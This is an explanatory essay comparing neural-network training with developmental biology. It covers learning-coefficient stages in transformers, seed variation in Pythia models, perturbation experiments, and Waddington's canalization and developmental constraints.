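Nobody can list the patterns in ordinary text and their strengths. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) looks for stages using the local learning coefficient (LLC), which measures the shape of the loss landscape around a point. Near a local minimum, V(ε) is the volume of weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher than at the minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a logarithmic factor, and the exponent λ is the LLC.

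For two weights with loss x² + y², the region with loss below ε is a disc with area πε, so the LLC is λ = 1. If the loss is only x², then y can vary freely, the region is a strip with width 2√ε, and λ = 1/2. Making ε 100 times smaller shrinks the disc's area by a factor of 100 but the strip's by only a factor of 10. A lower LLC therefore means there are more ways to vary the weights with little change in loss, and researchers also interpret it as a sign of a simpler solution.

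As with susceptibilities, the estimate for a real network comes from letting the weights wander at random near a checkpoint, with penalties for high loss and for straying too far:

λ ≈ nβ × (average loss while wandering − loss at the checkpoint)

Here n is the number of data samples and β sets how strongly the loss restrains the wandering. The theory defines the LLC only at a local minimum, and a network partway through training is usually not at one. Hoogland and colleagues reply that the estimates stay stable if the second penalty is strong enough. This supports using the estimates as measurements but leaves their theoretical meaning less certain.

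They computed the LLC throughout the training of a transformer with the same two-layer design as the one behind the "rainbow serpent", smoothed the curve, and marked a boundary wherever it briefly leveled off. They then searched for changes in the network's behavior and structure between the boundaries:

| Stage | Training steps | What forms |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0 to 900 | Predictions based on the current token alone |
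| LM2 | 900 to 6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens; use of token position |
| LM3 | 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, and with them better use of earlier context |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |

These stages are nearly the reverse of Piaget's, in which a child stays in one condition for years and then changes quickly. Here each stage is a long period of change, and the boundary between stages is a short pause. The method measures slope against the logarithm of training time, so a given slope per step counts ten times as much at step 10,000 as at step 1,000. A late pause therefore has to be flatter per step than an early one to count as a boundary.

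Development also crosses stage boundaries. The heads that would become previous-token and induction heads began to work together during LM2, before their attention or the network's output had measurably changed, and the attention of the previous-token heads kept sharpening through LM4. Within the stages, the parts of this circuit therefore develop much like overlapping waves.

The match between boundaries and abilities is encouraging, and similar divisions appeared with other seeds. But the researchers looked for changes after drawing the boundaries. In a network that is always learning something, a determined search might find a change between any two points in training. A useful control would be to place four boundaries at random many times and count how often the same measurements line up with them equally well.

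### Why a Bayesian learner would move in steps

The reason for expecting the LLC to mark stages comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights and updates all of them as data arrive. In singular learning theory, the region around a solution becomes more probable as its free energy falls, where

F ≈ nL + λ log n

and L is the solution's average loss on n samples. (The logarithm is natural, and the formula leaves out smaller terms.) The first part penalizes inaccuracy and grows in proportion to the data. The second penalizes complexity and grows much more slowly.

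If a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one's and an LLC 5 higher, it becomes the more probable of the two when 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, at about n = 4,170. With 1,000 samples, its advantage in accuracy is 10 and its penalty for complexity is about 34.5. The odds still favor the simple solution by about four to one at 4,000 samples, but they favor the complex one by more than 1,600 to one at 5,000, so a smooth increase in data produces a quick change of solution.

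An obvious objection is that large networks are trained by gradient descent, not Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner can shift its confidence to a distant solution without passing through the weights in between. Gradient descent holds one setting of the weights and changes it locally, so a ridge of higher loss can keep it in a worse solution indefinitely. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge many differences between the two processes and describe the theory as an analogy that guided their method. They support the analogy with earlier experiments by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues on small autoencoders, networks that compress their input and rebuild it. In those experiments, both processes moved rapidly between solutions, and the estimated LLC changed when they did.

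That reply is reasonable for a method of finding boundaries, since the measurements in the table don't depend on whether the theory applies, but it does not explain the boundaries. The LLC also fell during LM3, while the theory's usual transition raises it. A fall in the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of such stages an open problem.

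### A mouse that learns in plateaus

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) derived a similar formula for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. The formula replaces loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one. They used it to predict that training would move in jumps from simple behavior with high regret to complex behavior with low regret.

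They tested the prediction on a simulated mouse that looks for cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and on a random square in the rest. Early in training, a typical mouse moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. Later it headed for the top left corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way, and finally it learned to go straight to the cheese. The regret stayed nearly level during each of these periods and dropped quickly between them, while the average LLC across 25 networks rose from 28 to 126 to 329.

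This is much closer to Piaget's pattern of long plateaus and brief transitions. The result is also a real prediction, although the researchers chose the settings for these 25 networks because those settings most often produced two transitions. When the mouse lost less reward by taking a longer route, it skipped the middle behavior. When every cheese location was equally likely, the mouse had no reason to favor the corner, and the intermediate behaviors did not develop. So the sequence depends on both the task and the data, and another task may have a different sequence or none.

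Elliott and colleagues also leave open how Bayesian learning relates to gradient descent, but they suggest that n corresponds to the number of episodes seen so far, or batch size times training steps. If this holds literally, doubling the batch size should halve the number of steps before a transition. If the network is instead leaving a saddle, as a linear network does, a larger batch at the same learning rate should barely change the number of steps.

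### When two strategies compete

Siegler's strategies rise and decline because they compete for the same problems. Something similar can happen with in-context learning, a network's ability to work out a task from examples in its input. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with 50,000 weights to infer a linear rule from pairs of numbers. At first it ignored the examples and predicted zero, the best guess without them. From step 1,000 to 40,000 it learned to use them. After that it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse at inferring the rule when the inputs were unusually large. A method specialized for the training data seems to have replaced a general one, though the evidence is a change in performance, not direct observation of two methods.

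The free-energy formula can describe this kind of competition, and it does not always predict a sudden switch. If both gaps in the earlier example are ten times smaller, at 0.001 for loss and 0.5 for the LLC, the crossover stays at about 4,170 samples. But if these are the only two solutions, the complex one's share of the probability grows from 10% to 90% between about 1,440 and 6,590 samples, compared with about 3,920 and 4,420 for the original gaps. The theory therefore predicts a stage boundary when the solutions differ greatly in complexity and two overlapping waves when they differ little.

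Elliott and colleagues list several studies of such trade-offs in supervised networks, including 2025 work by Carroll and colleagues and by Wurgaft and colleagues. To tell whether a network switches between strategies or blends them, a researcher can calculate the answer each strategy would give to every test input and compare those answers with the network's at successive checkpoints. This is like asking a child how they solved each sum, and it would reveal a mixture of strategies that an average score hides.

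### Smooth loss in larger models

The smooth loss curves that Murfet described to The Cognitive Revolution are compatible with both stages and waves, because the loss is an average over many kinds of text. To break down that average, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, followed the loss on each example separately and divided each change in it among different directions in the space of weights. Each direction's share is roughly the slope of the example's loss in that direction times the distance the weights moved along it, plus a correction for curvature. Adding up these shares over time gives a learning curve for one example in one direction. A clustering program then groups examples with similar curves.

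The first test used a transformer with 9 million weights learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping the plain loss curves separated the digits by position but could not pick out the cases that involve carrying a one. Only 51% of the examples in the best group involved a carry, compared with 97% when grouping the divided curves. In a model with 40 million weights trained on Wikipedia, the method found grammatical groups, such as places where "to" or "from" comes after the first clause of a sentence.

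This is good evidence that the average loss conceals separate skills, but weaker evidence that the skills arrive suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve's slope changes most, and even a gradual curve has such a moment. They report that 35.5% of their groups had a breakthrough after the overall loss had leveled off, compared with none for the plain loss curves. That figure shows that learning continues without appearing in the overall loss, but slow waves could produce it too. The 97% also comes from the best of many groups, since the method clusters the examples again for every direction.

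In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied much larger models, with 410 million to 13 billion weights. Their implicit curriculum hypothesis is that language models acquire skills in a stable order, with simple skills before the combinations that depend on them. They wrote 91 small tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", putting a word in capitals, or doing both. For each model, they noted the first checkpoint at which it got 80% of a task's answers right. The order was similar across 45 pairs of models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would be an identical order). Copying came early, followed by changes of case, word endings, and then translation and other tasks that need knowledge.

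The combined tasks fit less neatly. In 54 of 76 cases the combined task came no earlier than its parts, in 19 it came before one of them, and in three before both. A model that can produce "RUNNING" before it reliably produces "running" has not built the first skill on the second in any simple way. The correlation may also be somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues placed all the tasks that a model never mastered at the end of its list, so tasks too hard for every model count as agreement.

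The similarity also largely disappeared when they dated each skill by when the model reached a fraction of its own best score. They suggest that a weak model can reach such a fraction early without being competent. The linear network shows a related effect. With the larger starting weights, the patterns of strength 4, 2 and 1 reach 10% of their final strength at 0.18, 0.19 and 0, which puts the weakest first. They reach a fixed level of 0.5 at 0.21, 0.46 and 1.10, in order of strength, even though their curves overlap throughout. A common order therefore supports one of Piaget's claims but does not show that there are stages.

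### Counting how many skills are changing

The most direct way to tell stages from overlapping waves is to track many skills separately and count how many are between 10% and 90% of their final level at each checkpoint. If training has broad stages, unrelated skills should change together and then level off together, so the count should alternate between high and low. If skills develop in overlapping waves, the count should stay fairly even. A count that stays at zero or one would indicate that skills are acquired one at a time, which is orderly but lacks the breadth of a Piagetian stage.

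This count has an advantage over measures of suddenness because plotting training on a logarithmic scale can make a late change look abrupt but cannot alter which rises overlap. Liu and colleagues' tasks would suit this count, although about 20 checkpoints per model are too few to time a quick rise. Some rises will also bunch together by chance. To estimate how much, a researcher could shift the start of each skill's curve at random within the run, without changing its shape, and repeat this a thousand times. The real run would favor stages only if its rises were bunched well beyond those in the shuffled runs.

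Shrinking the starting weights would then help identify the cause. If skills overlap because they all begin to improve at once, smaller weights should separate them in time, as they do in the linear network. If one skill depends on another, it should still appear later even with large starting weights, and withholding the data that teach the earlier skill should delay it further.

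## Measuring canalization across training runs

Stages and overlapping waves both describe the course of a single training run. A run with another seed might take a different course, so a researcher who wants to generalize has to know how similar runs are to each other. Biologists call this kind of reliability canalization, and some philosophers define innateness by it. A researcher can look for canalization in training by comparing runs with many different seeds, or by disturbing one run and seeing where it ends up.

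In 1942 Waddington wrote that natural selection adjusts development to produce "one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions", a definition that *Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm* quotes in full. Similar outcomes alone do not meet this definition, because flies with identical genes in identical vials would look alike even if a slight chill could have deformed them all. *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness* therefore separates how much the causes of variation differ between individuals from how strongly those causes affect them, and canalization means that the effects are weak.

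*A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form* points out that biologists use "canalization" both for low variation in a population and for whatever mechanism keeps an individual's development on course. Comparing training runs with different random seeds measures the variation, but finding the mechanism requires disturbing a run.

### Heat, ether and fruit flies

In *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, Waddington (1953) used a wild strain of fruit flies from Edinburgh whose wings were always normal at ordinary temperatures. He heated pupae to 40 °C for four hours, starting 17 to 23 hours after they formed. In the first batch, 747 of 2,213 flies (34%) emerged "crossveinless", meaning that a short vein that joins two long ones had a gap or was missing.

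Waddington then bred two lines, one only from crossveinless flies and the other only from normal ones, and repeated the heat shock in every generation. From the fifth generation he treated only pupae aged 21 to 23 hours, the most sensitive age. In the crossveinless line, the share of affected flies rose from 62% in that generation to 98% in the twentieth. In the other line, the share fell from 34% to 7% by the sixteenth, then climbed to 27% and fell again, which he could not explain.

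He also examined unheated flies from the crossveinless line. All had normal wings until generation 14, when a few were crossveinless. He bred selectively from such flies to produce four lines in which 67% to 95% of flies were crossveinless at 25 °C without heat shock. Waddington called this genetic assimilation, because a trait that had depended on the environment now depended on the genes.

The wild strain probably contained the necessary gene variants from the start. Selection worked immediately and the effect involved many genes, so new mutations would have to have been implausibly frequent. Noble's *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics* quotes Waddington's later report that assimilation failed in inbred lines, which have little genetic variation. *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations* (Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues, 2025) reports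 assimilation of a different vein trait in inbred flies, but also traces it to variants that were already present.

Waddington believed that selection had also canalized the new path of development, so that flies followed it even under normal conditions. A simpler explanation is that a fly loses the vein when the combined effect of its genetic variants exceeds a threshold, and heat lowers that threshold. Selection could then increase the combined effect until flies crossed the threshold without heat, even if development became no more stable. Marzec, in *Reexamining Waddington*, likewise concludes that genetic assimilation does not require canalization. Waddington's own figures fit this view, because the line with 68% crossveinless flies at 25 °C had 100% at 18 °C, and a well-canalized trait should not depend so much on temperature.

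In a similar experiment, Waddington exposed fly embryos to ether vapor. Some developed the bithorax form, in which the small balancing organs behind the wings grow to resemble a second pair of wings. After fewer than 30 generations of selection, this form appeared in untreated flies, according to *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals*. When other researchers repeated the selection in 1996, ten minutes of ether produced the bithorax form in 13% of flies at first and in about 45% after eight generations. Certain variants of *Ubx*, a gene that controls the identity of that body segment, became more common at the same time.

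Neural network training has no counterpart to this breeding, but researchers can still apply something like the heat shock. The Edinburgh flies all looked normal, but about a third of them reacted differently from the rest when heated. Networks trained from different seeds may also differ in ways that appear only when researchers disturb them, even if their test scores are equal.

### Robustness that nobody selected for

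Waddington thought canalization evolves because natural selection favors a particular form and therefore also favors anything that protects that form. Wagner (1997), in *Does Evolutionary Plasticity Evolve?*, tested this idea in simulated networks of genes that switch each other on and off. After long selection for one pattern of gene activity, far fewer mutations changed the pattern.

Siegal and Bergman (2002), in *Waddington’s canalization revisited*, asked whether the favored pattern was necessary. In their model, ten genes have activity levels s between −1 (off) and 1 (on), and a table of weights w records how strongly gene j affects gene i. At each step

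sᵢ(t+1) = f(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ(t)), with f(x) = 2/(1 + e^(−100x)) − 1

The function f pushes almost any sum to nearly 1 or −1. If the levels settle within 100 steps, they become the organism's form; otherwise, the organism dies. A population of 500 starts as copies of one founder and reproduces for 400 generations. Offspring inherit rows of the table at random from two parents, and about one in ten acquires a mutation.

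Siegal and Bergman first weakened selection for a particular pattern and then removed it, so that any organism whose gene activity reached a stable state could survive. Sensitivity to mutation still fell. It also fell when they let every pair of parents keep trying until they had one viable offspring, which removed the advantage of pairs with more viable young. Networks with 75% of the possible connections ended up less sensitive than sparser ones, although they had not started out less sensitive. In these dense networks, the share of mutations that still allowed development to reach a stable state rose from 73% to 95%.

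A case with two genes shows how this can happen. Suppose development settles only if gene 1 stays on regardless of what gene 2 does, which requires w₁₁ to be larger than the absolute value of w₁₂. A mutation replaces w₁₂ with a random number between −1 and 1. The organism survives 60% of such mutations if w₁₁ is 0.6 and 90% if it is 0.9. Organisms with the larger value therefore leave more viable offspring, and the population drifts toward robust networks even though nothing rewards robustness itself. Huerta-Sanchez and Durrett (2006) analyzed a two-gene version in detail in *Wagner’s Canalization Model* and concluded that the evolution of robustness is merely selection for higher fertility. This explanation applies to most of the simulations, but even when every pair leaves exactly one offspring, the same advantage can still operate among siblings.

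*Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* adds that the chemistry of gene regulation may also produce robustness, without any selection.

Both explanations have plausible parallels in training. Engineers abandon settings that make the loss diverge and reuse those that work, so widely used training recipes have passed through a filter much like the one in the simulations. This filtering may partly explain why runs agree, although nobody selected for agreement. To test this, a researcher could draw settings at random, keep those that train successfully, and check whether results vary more across seeds under those settings than under an established recipe.

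### Fifty runs of one family of models

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest public comparison of seeds for this kind of language model. It adds nine new seeds to the original for each of five sizes of the Pythia language models, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Each of the 50 runs lasted 143,000 steps and has 154 checkpoints.

Average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was much the same for all seeds of a given size, with two exceptions. To see whether the models also chose the same answers, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

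κ = (p − p₀)/(1 − p₀)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models agree, and p₀ is the share expected by chance. With four equally popular options, p₀ is 25%, so a kappa of 0.7 means agreement on 77.5% of questions and a kappa of 0.5 means 62.5%.

Agreement with the original seed peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that agreement peaked early because the models were all choosing the same wrong answers. For example, if every model preferred whichever answer contained the most common words, they would agree without understanding the questions, and kappa would not correct for that.

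The researchers also compared each checkpoint with the last one from the same run. The kappa for this comparison reached about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed level until step 10,000 and then rose until the end of training. So at step 10,000, a model agreed with its own final version about as much as it agreed with a different seed at the same step. Over the next 133,000 steps, each model's answers moved closer to its final ones, but agreement between seeds did not increase.

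Models with equal scores can still have many such disagreements. Two models could both get 60% of four-option questions right, with a kappa of 0.5, if both were right on 47.5% of questions, each was right alone on another 12.5%, and they gave the same wrong answer on 15%. On a quarter of the questions, only one of them would be right.

To compare how training runs progressed, van der Wal and colleagues summarized the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their overall size and variance. They then used a statistical model to assign each checkpoint to one of five states. Nearly all runs passed through the states in the same order and at similar times. In the model with 160 million weights, for example, the second change of state came at about step 18,000 in every run, give or take 800 steps. But in the model with 410 million weights, it came at about step 35,000, give or take 24,000,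 even with the two exceptional runs excluded.

These two runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model, were the only ones with spikes in the loss. Both entered the third state too early, failed to move on to the fourth in the usual way and returned to earlier states. Their accuracy dropped suddenly, and they still counted as outliers at the end of training. The changes in the weights appeared well before the drop in accuracy, but predicting a run's final accuracy from its states required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, too late to save much computation.

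### Changing one weight

Changing the seed is a large disturbance, since it replaces every starting weight. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made much smaller disturbances under tighter control:

1. Choose the starting weights.
2. Train the network until a chosen moment.
3. Copy it, and add a small disturbance to the weights of one copy.
4. Train both copies to the end on the same batches in the same order, with all other randomness also identical.
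5. Measure how far apart they are.

Any difference at the end must come from the disturbance, because step 4 eliminates every other source.

Their main measure is the loss barrier. Draw a straight line between the final weights of the two copies, θ and θ′, and calculate the loss along it:

B = max [L(αθ + (1−α)θ′) − αL(θ) − (1−α)L(θ′)], for α between 0 and 1

The one-weight loss (w² − 1)² is 0 at the solutions w = −1 and w = 1 but rises to 1 halfway between them, so the barrier is 1. Kwok and colleagues say that networks with no barrier between them share a basin. They mean a region of low loss connected by straight lines, which is different from an attractor's basin in earlier sections. Networks with a barrier between them may still be connected by a curved path of low loss.

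Most of the experiments used a small network that sorts photographs into ten classes. At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to send the copies to solutions with a barrier between them. The same small disturbances produced much lower barriers when made 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only disturbances of about 10% of the scale of the starting weights produced any barrier.

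Some of this growing stability could arise simply because the learning rate fell toward the end of the run and late disturbances had less time to grow. But neither explains the increase during the first 0.5% of the run, when the learning rate was still rising and nearly all of the training remained. The network itself must have become less sensitive during those first steps.

The barriers might also have come from the harmless swaps of hidden units described earlier. Kwok and colleagues tested this by using an algorithm to match the two copies' neurons as closely as it could, but this did not lower the barriers. The algorithm may have missed a better match, but the copies' internal responses to the same images also differed more when the barriers were higher. These results are good evidence that the copies had found different solutions.

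Training settings affected stability. Larger batches, a slower initial increase in the learning rate, and a wider network with fewer layers all reduced the barriers. The Adam optimizer and a penalty on large weights raised them. Even the wider network with the slower learning-rate increase remained unstable at the start.

Networks do not always become more stable with more training. Kwok and colleagues took BERT, an older language model, after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million training steps, and trained each version further on each of five new tasks. On two of the tasks, the version with the most previous training was the most easily disturbed. They also found cases of this in OLMo, a larger language model.

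### What counts as the same outcome

*PolyPythias* makes training look reliable, while *The Butterfly Effect* makes it look chaotic. The results are compatible, because runs can agree in one respect and differ in another:

| Level | Across seeds | After a disturbance | Is it canalized? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Different from the start | Early changes lead to separate solutions; small late ones do not | Not early in training; partly later |
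| Individual answers | Kappa settles near 0.5 | Internal responses differ, especially after early or large changes | No |
| Average skill | Similar in 48 of 50 runs | Disturbed copies usually perform about equally well | Yes, for small disturbances |
| Order of learning | Mostly the same | Little direct evidence in language models | Possibly |

The evidence for canalization is strongest for average skill. The disturbed image classifiers reached different solutions but performed about as well as the undisturbed copies. The two runs with loss spikes show the limits of this recovery, but nobody disturbed them deliberately, so the size of the shock is unknown. Training also directly reduces the loss, which helps average skill recover. A skill that contributes little to the loss gets less of this correction.

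Two copies with no loss barrier between them can still have weights some distance apart. In that case the disturbance did little harm, but nothing corrected it. Kwok and colleagues found that such copies could also differ in their internal responses. Waddington's idea was stronger, since he supposed that each path of development is itself stable against small disturbances, as *Canalization of Gene Expression and Domain Shifts in the Drosophila Blastoderm* explains. If that held for the weights, the distance between the copies would shrink.

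The order of learning is harder to judge because runs of the same model size share a learning-rate schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues note that the models' internal representations changed fastest around step 2,000, when the learning rate peaked, and then more slowly as it declined. Runs with different seeds may therefore change together because the schedule controls how fast they change. Changing the schedule would show whether the phases keep their order and whether their timing depends on the schedule.

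Evidence from different architectures partly avoids this problem. Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2024), in *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold*, studied image classifiers with different designs, sizes, training methods and starting weights. They represented each network as a single point in a space with a vast number of dimensions, using the probabilities it gave to every class for every image. As the networks trained, their points stayed close to one surface with only a few dimensions. Different architectures took distinguishable paths along this surface, while most other choices made little difference. Larger networks followed similar paths to smaller ones, but faster.

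Some of this similarity is unavoidable. An untrained classifier usually spreads its probabilities fairly evenly, and a successful one gives most of the probability to the right class, so any two successful runs start and end with similar predictions. A few dimensions can also capture most of the change in the predictions while leaving out differences that matter for individual answers. The most relevant result for canalization is that networks starting from very different predictions still approached the solution along a similar surface. Their return to the usual course is closer to Waddington's definition than any agreement among ordinary seeds. However, this result is for image classifiers and does not show that language models would recover in the same way.

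### Testing for recovery

Measuring recovery takes at least two measurements after the disturbance. Let d be the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed copies, and calculate

r = d at the end of training / d just after the disturbance

Let r be the final difference between the disturbed and undisturbed copies divided by the difference just after the disturbance. The copies have moved closer together if r is below 1 and further apart if it is above 1. A researcher should calculate r separately for the weights, the answers, the accuracy and the order in which skills appear. Suppose a disturbance lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points and changes 5% of the answers, and by the end of training the accuracy gap is 1 point but 30% of the answers differ. Then r is 0.25 for accuracy and 6 for answers, so the disturbed copy has recovered most of its accuracy while its answers have moved further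 from those of the undisturbed copy. If two ordinary runs with different seeds also disagree on 30% of answers, the disturbed copy's answers have become as different as those of an unrelated run.

The disturbance must be large enough to have an effect but small enough that the run can recover. Testing several sizes at several checkpoints, as Kwok and colleagues did, shows where recovery stops.

Studies that compare seeds often use too few runs. If one run in five goes wrong, three seeds will all look normal about half the time, and even ten will do so about 11% of the time. The smaller Pythia models had no outliers among ten seeds at each size, but that result is compatible with a true outlier rate as high as 26% at any one size. The usual rule for spotting outliers can also fail. Van der Wal and colleagues looked for runs more than two standard deviations from the average, but two equally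 bad runs out of ten inflate the standard deviation so much that neither can exceed that limit. Plotting every run avoids this problem. It also shows when the average describes no actual run because the scores form two clusters, as in the addition experiments described earlier.

Differences in neuron order make networks harder to compare across seeds than across copies of one run, because separate seeds have no common starting point to keep their neurons in the same order. Comparing the networks' outputs avoids this problem.

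A difference between seeds could come from either the starting weights or the data order. Training five sets of starting weights on each of five data orders would take 25 runs and separate the two. If runs with the same starting weights turn out alike regardless of data order, the outcome depends mainly on the starting weights. If runs with the same data order turn out alike instead, the data order matters more, and changing it would be the better way to steer a run.

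## Finding which outcomes development can reach

Training runs with different seeds may end up alike because disturbed runs recover, as canalization implies, or because the network was never likely to produce anything else. Biologists call the second explanation a developmental constraint, meaning a bias or limit on the forms that can arise that comes from how development works rather than from selection. To test for one, a researcher removes selection and sees which forms still appear. With a small neural network, this means setting the weights randomly and recording what the untrained network computes.

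### Spandrels and clam shells

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) takes its main example from St. Mark's Cathedral in Venice. The cathedral's dome rests on rounded arches, and where two arches meet at right angles they leave a tapering triangular space called a spandrel. Putting a dome on four arches always creates four spandrels. The artists used these spaces for mosaics of the evangelists, which fit so well that a visitor might wrongly think the architect made the spaces for them.

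Gould and Lewontin accused many biologists of the visitor's mistake. These "adaptationists" split an animal into traits, explained each as natural selection's best solution to some problem, and replaced any explanation that failed with another of the same kind. One such biologist had placed a stuffed male bluebird near two nests and found that the resident males attacked it less after the eggs were laid. He concluded that males guard most fiercely when a rival could still father the young. However, he had used the same nests three times, so the birds may have learned that the model was harmless. Showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid would have tested this.

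Their best biological case came from the paleontologist Adolf Seilacher. The same slanting pattern occurs in many groups of mollusks as ribs, grooves or colors. It usually has no apparent use, and some clams with colored patterns live buried in sediment where nothing can see them. But in one flattened clam, the pattern forms translucent windows over the algae that live inside the shell. Since the pattern also appears where selection would not favor it, it probably comes from the way shells grow.

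John Maynard Smith and colleagues gave the usual definition of developmental constraints in 1985. *The legacy and evolvability of Pere Alberch’s ideas* (Nuño de la Rosa and Müller, 2024) quotes it as "biases on the production of variant phenotypes, or limitations on phenotypic variability" that result from the makeup or dynamics of development. A phenotype is an organism's observable form. If a hard limit prevents a form from ever arising, selection cannot favor it, however useful it would be, but selection can still spread a form that a bias makes rare once it arises.

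### Which toe disappears first

Pere Alberch, one of Maynard Smith's coauthors, imagined letting a population breed at random for generations with as little selection as possible. If development imposed no bias, the animals should come to fill most of the range of conceivable forms; otherwise they should cluster in a few parts of it. In the 1980s he and Emily Gale tried a more practical method. They disturbed the growth of embryos and looked at the deformities, which selection could not have shaped because the deformed animals had no adaptive advantage.

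*The Logic of Monsters* (Sánchez Arteaga, 2024) describes how Alberch and Gale soaked filter paper in colchicine, a drug that stops cells from dividing, and laid it for 25 minutes on the bud that would become an animal's left hind foot. The untreated right foot served as a comparison, and other buds were treated the same way with a harmless solution. More than 90% of the animals survived. About a third of the treated feet lost a whole toe in both species studied, the frog *Xenopus laevis* and the axolotl, a salamander. The frog usually lost the first toe, whereas the axolotl lost only the fifth.

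Related wild species that have lost toes during evolution show the same difference. *The role of timing in the development and evolution of the limb* explains that the last toe to form is the first to disappear, and that frogs and salamanders form their toes in different orders. Apparently a bud with too few cells runs out of them before it forms the last toe. The match with wild species is the most persuasive part of the evidence, because without it the result might only show how colchicine affects late-growing tissue.

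The constraint on frogs makes the loss of certain toes more likely but doesn't rule out losing others, as some frogs have. *Digits Lost or Gained?* cites a count of 62 digit losses in 53 lineages of lizards and their relatives, and studies suggesting that some lineages later regained digits.

Frietson Galis and colleagues objected that evolution usually removes a digit by destroying a rudiment that has already formed. In their view, animals keep five digits because the genes involved also affect other parts of the body, so most changes do harm. Nuño de la Rosa and Müller reply that this explains why the number of digits rarely changes, while Alberch wanted to explain which digits are lost first. The reply is fair, but it limits the experiment to showing the order of loss, and selection may still determine whether a species loses a toe at all.

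### The adaptationists' reply

Queller (1995), in *The Spaniels of St. Marx and the Panglossian Paradox*, conceded that biologists in the 1970s had sometimes proposed adaptive explanations faster than they tested them. But he argued that such explanations are testable and that many had since held up. He also pointed out that a large share of the papers citing Gould and Lewontin consider the alternatives to adaptation, explain why they don't fit the case, and settle on adaptation.

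Other defenders of natural selection accepted that constraints exist but thought them too weak to matter much. According to Brigandt's *From Developmental Constraint to Evolvability*, Charlesworth, Lande and Slatkin claimed in 1982 that constraints had always been part of standard theory. Brigandt objects that none of their mathematical models took constraints into account effectively.

The reply is strongest against a bias, which makes a variant rare but not impossible. If a useful variant arises once in a million births, a large population under steady selection will eventually acquire it. But even strong selection cannot spread a variant that cannot arise. Brigandt adds, following the philosopher Ron Amundson, that even a perfectly adapted trait needs a developmental explanation, because development had to produce it before selection could favor it. The two sides are therefore partly answering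 different questions. A researcher who wants to know how much a constraint matters has to measure how often each form arises.

### Counting what random weights compute

For networks, that measurement takes five steps:

1. Fix the architecture and the range of the random weights.
2. Draw a set of weights and record the network's output for every possible input, without training.
3. Repeat many times and count how often each function (each complete list of outputs) appears.
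4. Train many networks on the same examples and count the functions they end with.
5. Compare these counts with those of the random networks that happen to fit the same examples.

Without step 5, a researcher could mistake the influence of the data for a constraint.

A single neuron with two inputs is small enough to solve exactly. Each input is 0 or 1, so there are four possible input pairs and 2⁴ = 16 functions. The neuron outputs 1 if b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. Here b, w₁ and w₂ are each a random number between −1 and 1.

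One of the functions is AND, which is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If b = −c, then w₁ and w₂ must both be below c while their sum is above it. The pairs that satisfy this fill a triangle of area c²/2 in a square of area 4. Averaged over all values of b, the fraction of the square they fill is 1/48, or 2.1%. XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1, never appears. It requires b + w₁ and b + w₂ to be above zero, with b at or below zero. Adding the first two conditions gives b + w₁ + w₂ > −b, and −b is at least zero, so the neuron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

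The table gives the share of random draws that produce each function. If all 16 were equally likely, each would have 6.25%.

| Function (share for each one) | Threshold neuron, inputs 0 and 1 | Threshold neuron, inputs −1 and 1 | Sine neuron with very large weights, inputs 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0; always 1 | 27.1% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Copy or reverse one input (four functions) | 4.2% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
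| AND and its opposite | 2.1% | 6.25% | 4.2% |
| Six others that single out one input pair | 4.2% | 6.25% | 4.2% |
| XOR and its opposite | 0% | 0% | 8.3% |

The threshold neuron cannot compute XOR. This is a hard limit, but adding a hidden layer removes it, because a network with two hidden neurons can compute XOR. The neuron can compute AND, but a bias affects how often it does. That bias depends on details that seem minor. For example, writing the inputs as −1 and 1 cuts the share of "always 0" outcomes by more than two thirds.

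### From 16 functions to 10³⁸

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2018) carried out the random draws on a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and one binary output. The inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. The researchers checked that the network could express almost all of them. If all were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice in ten million draws would be about 1 in 10²⁵, so even one repeat would be strong evidence of a bias.

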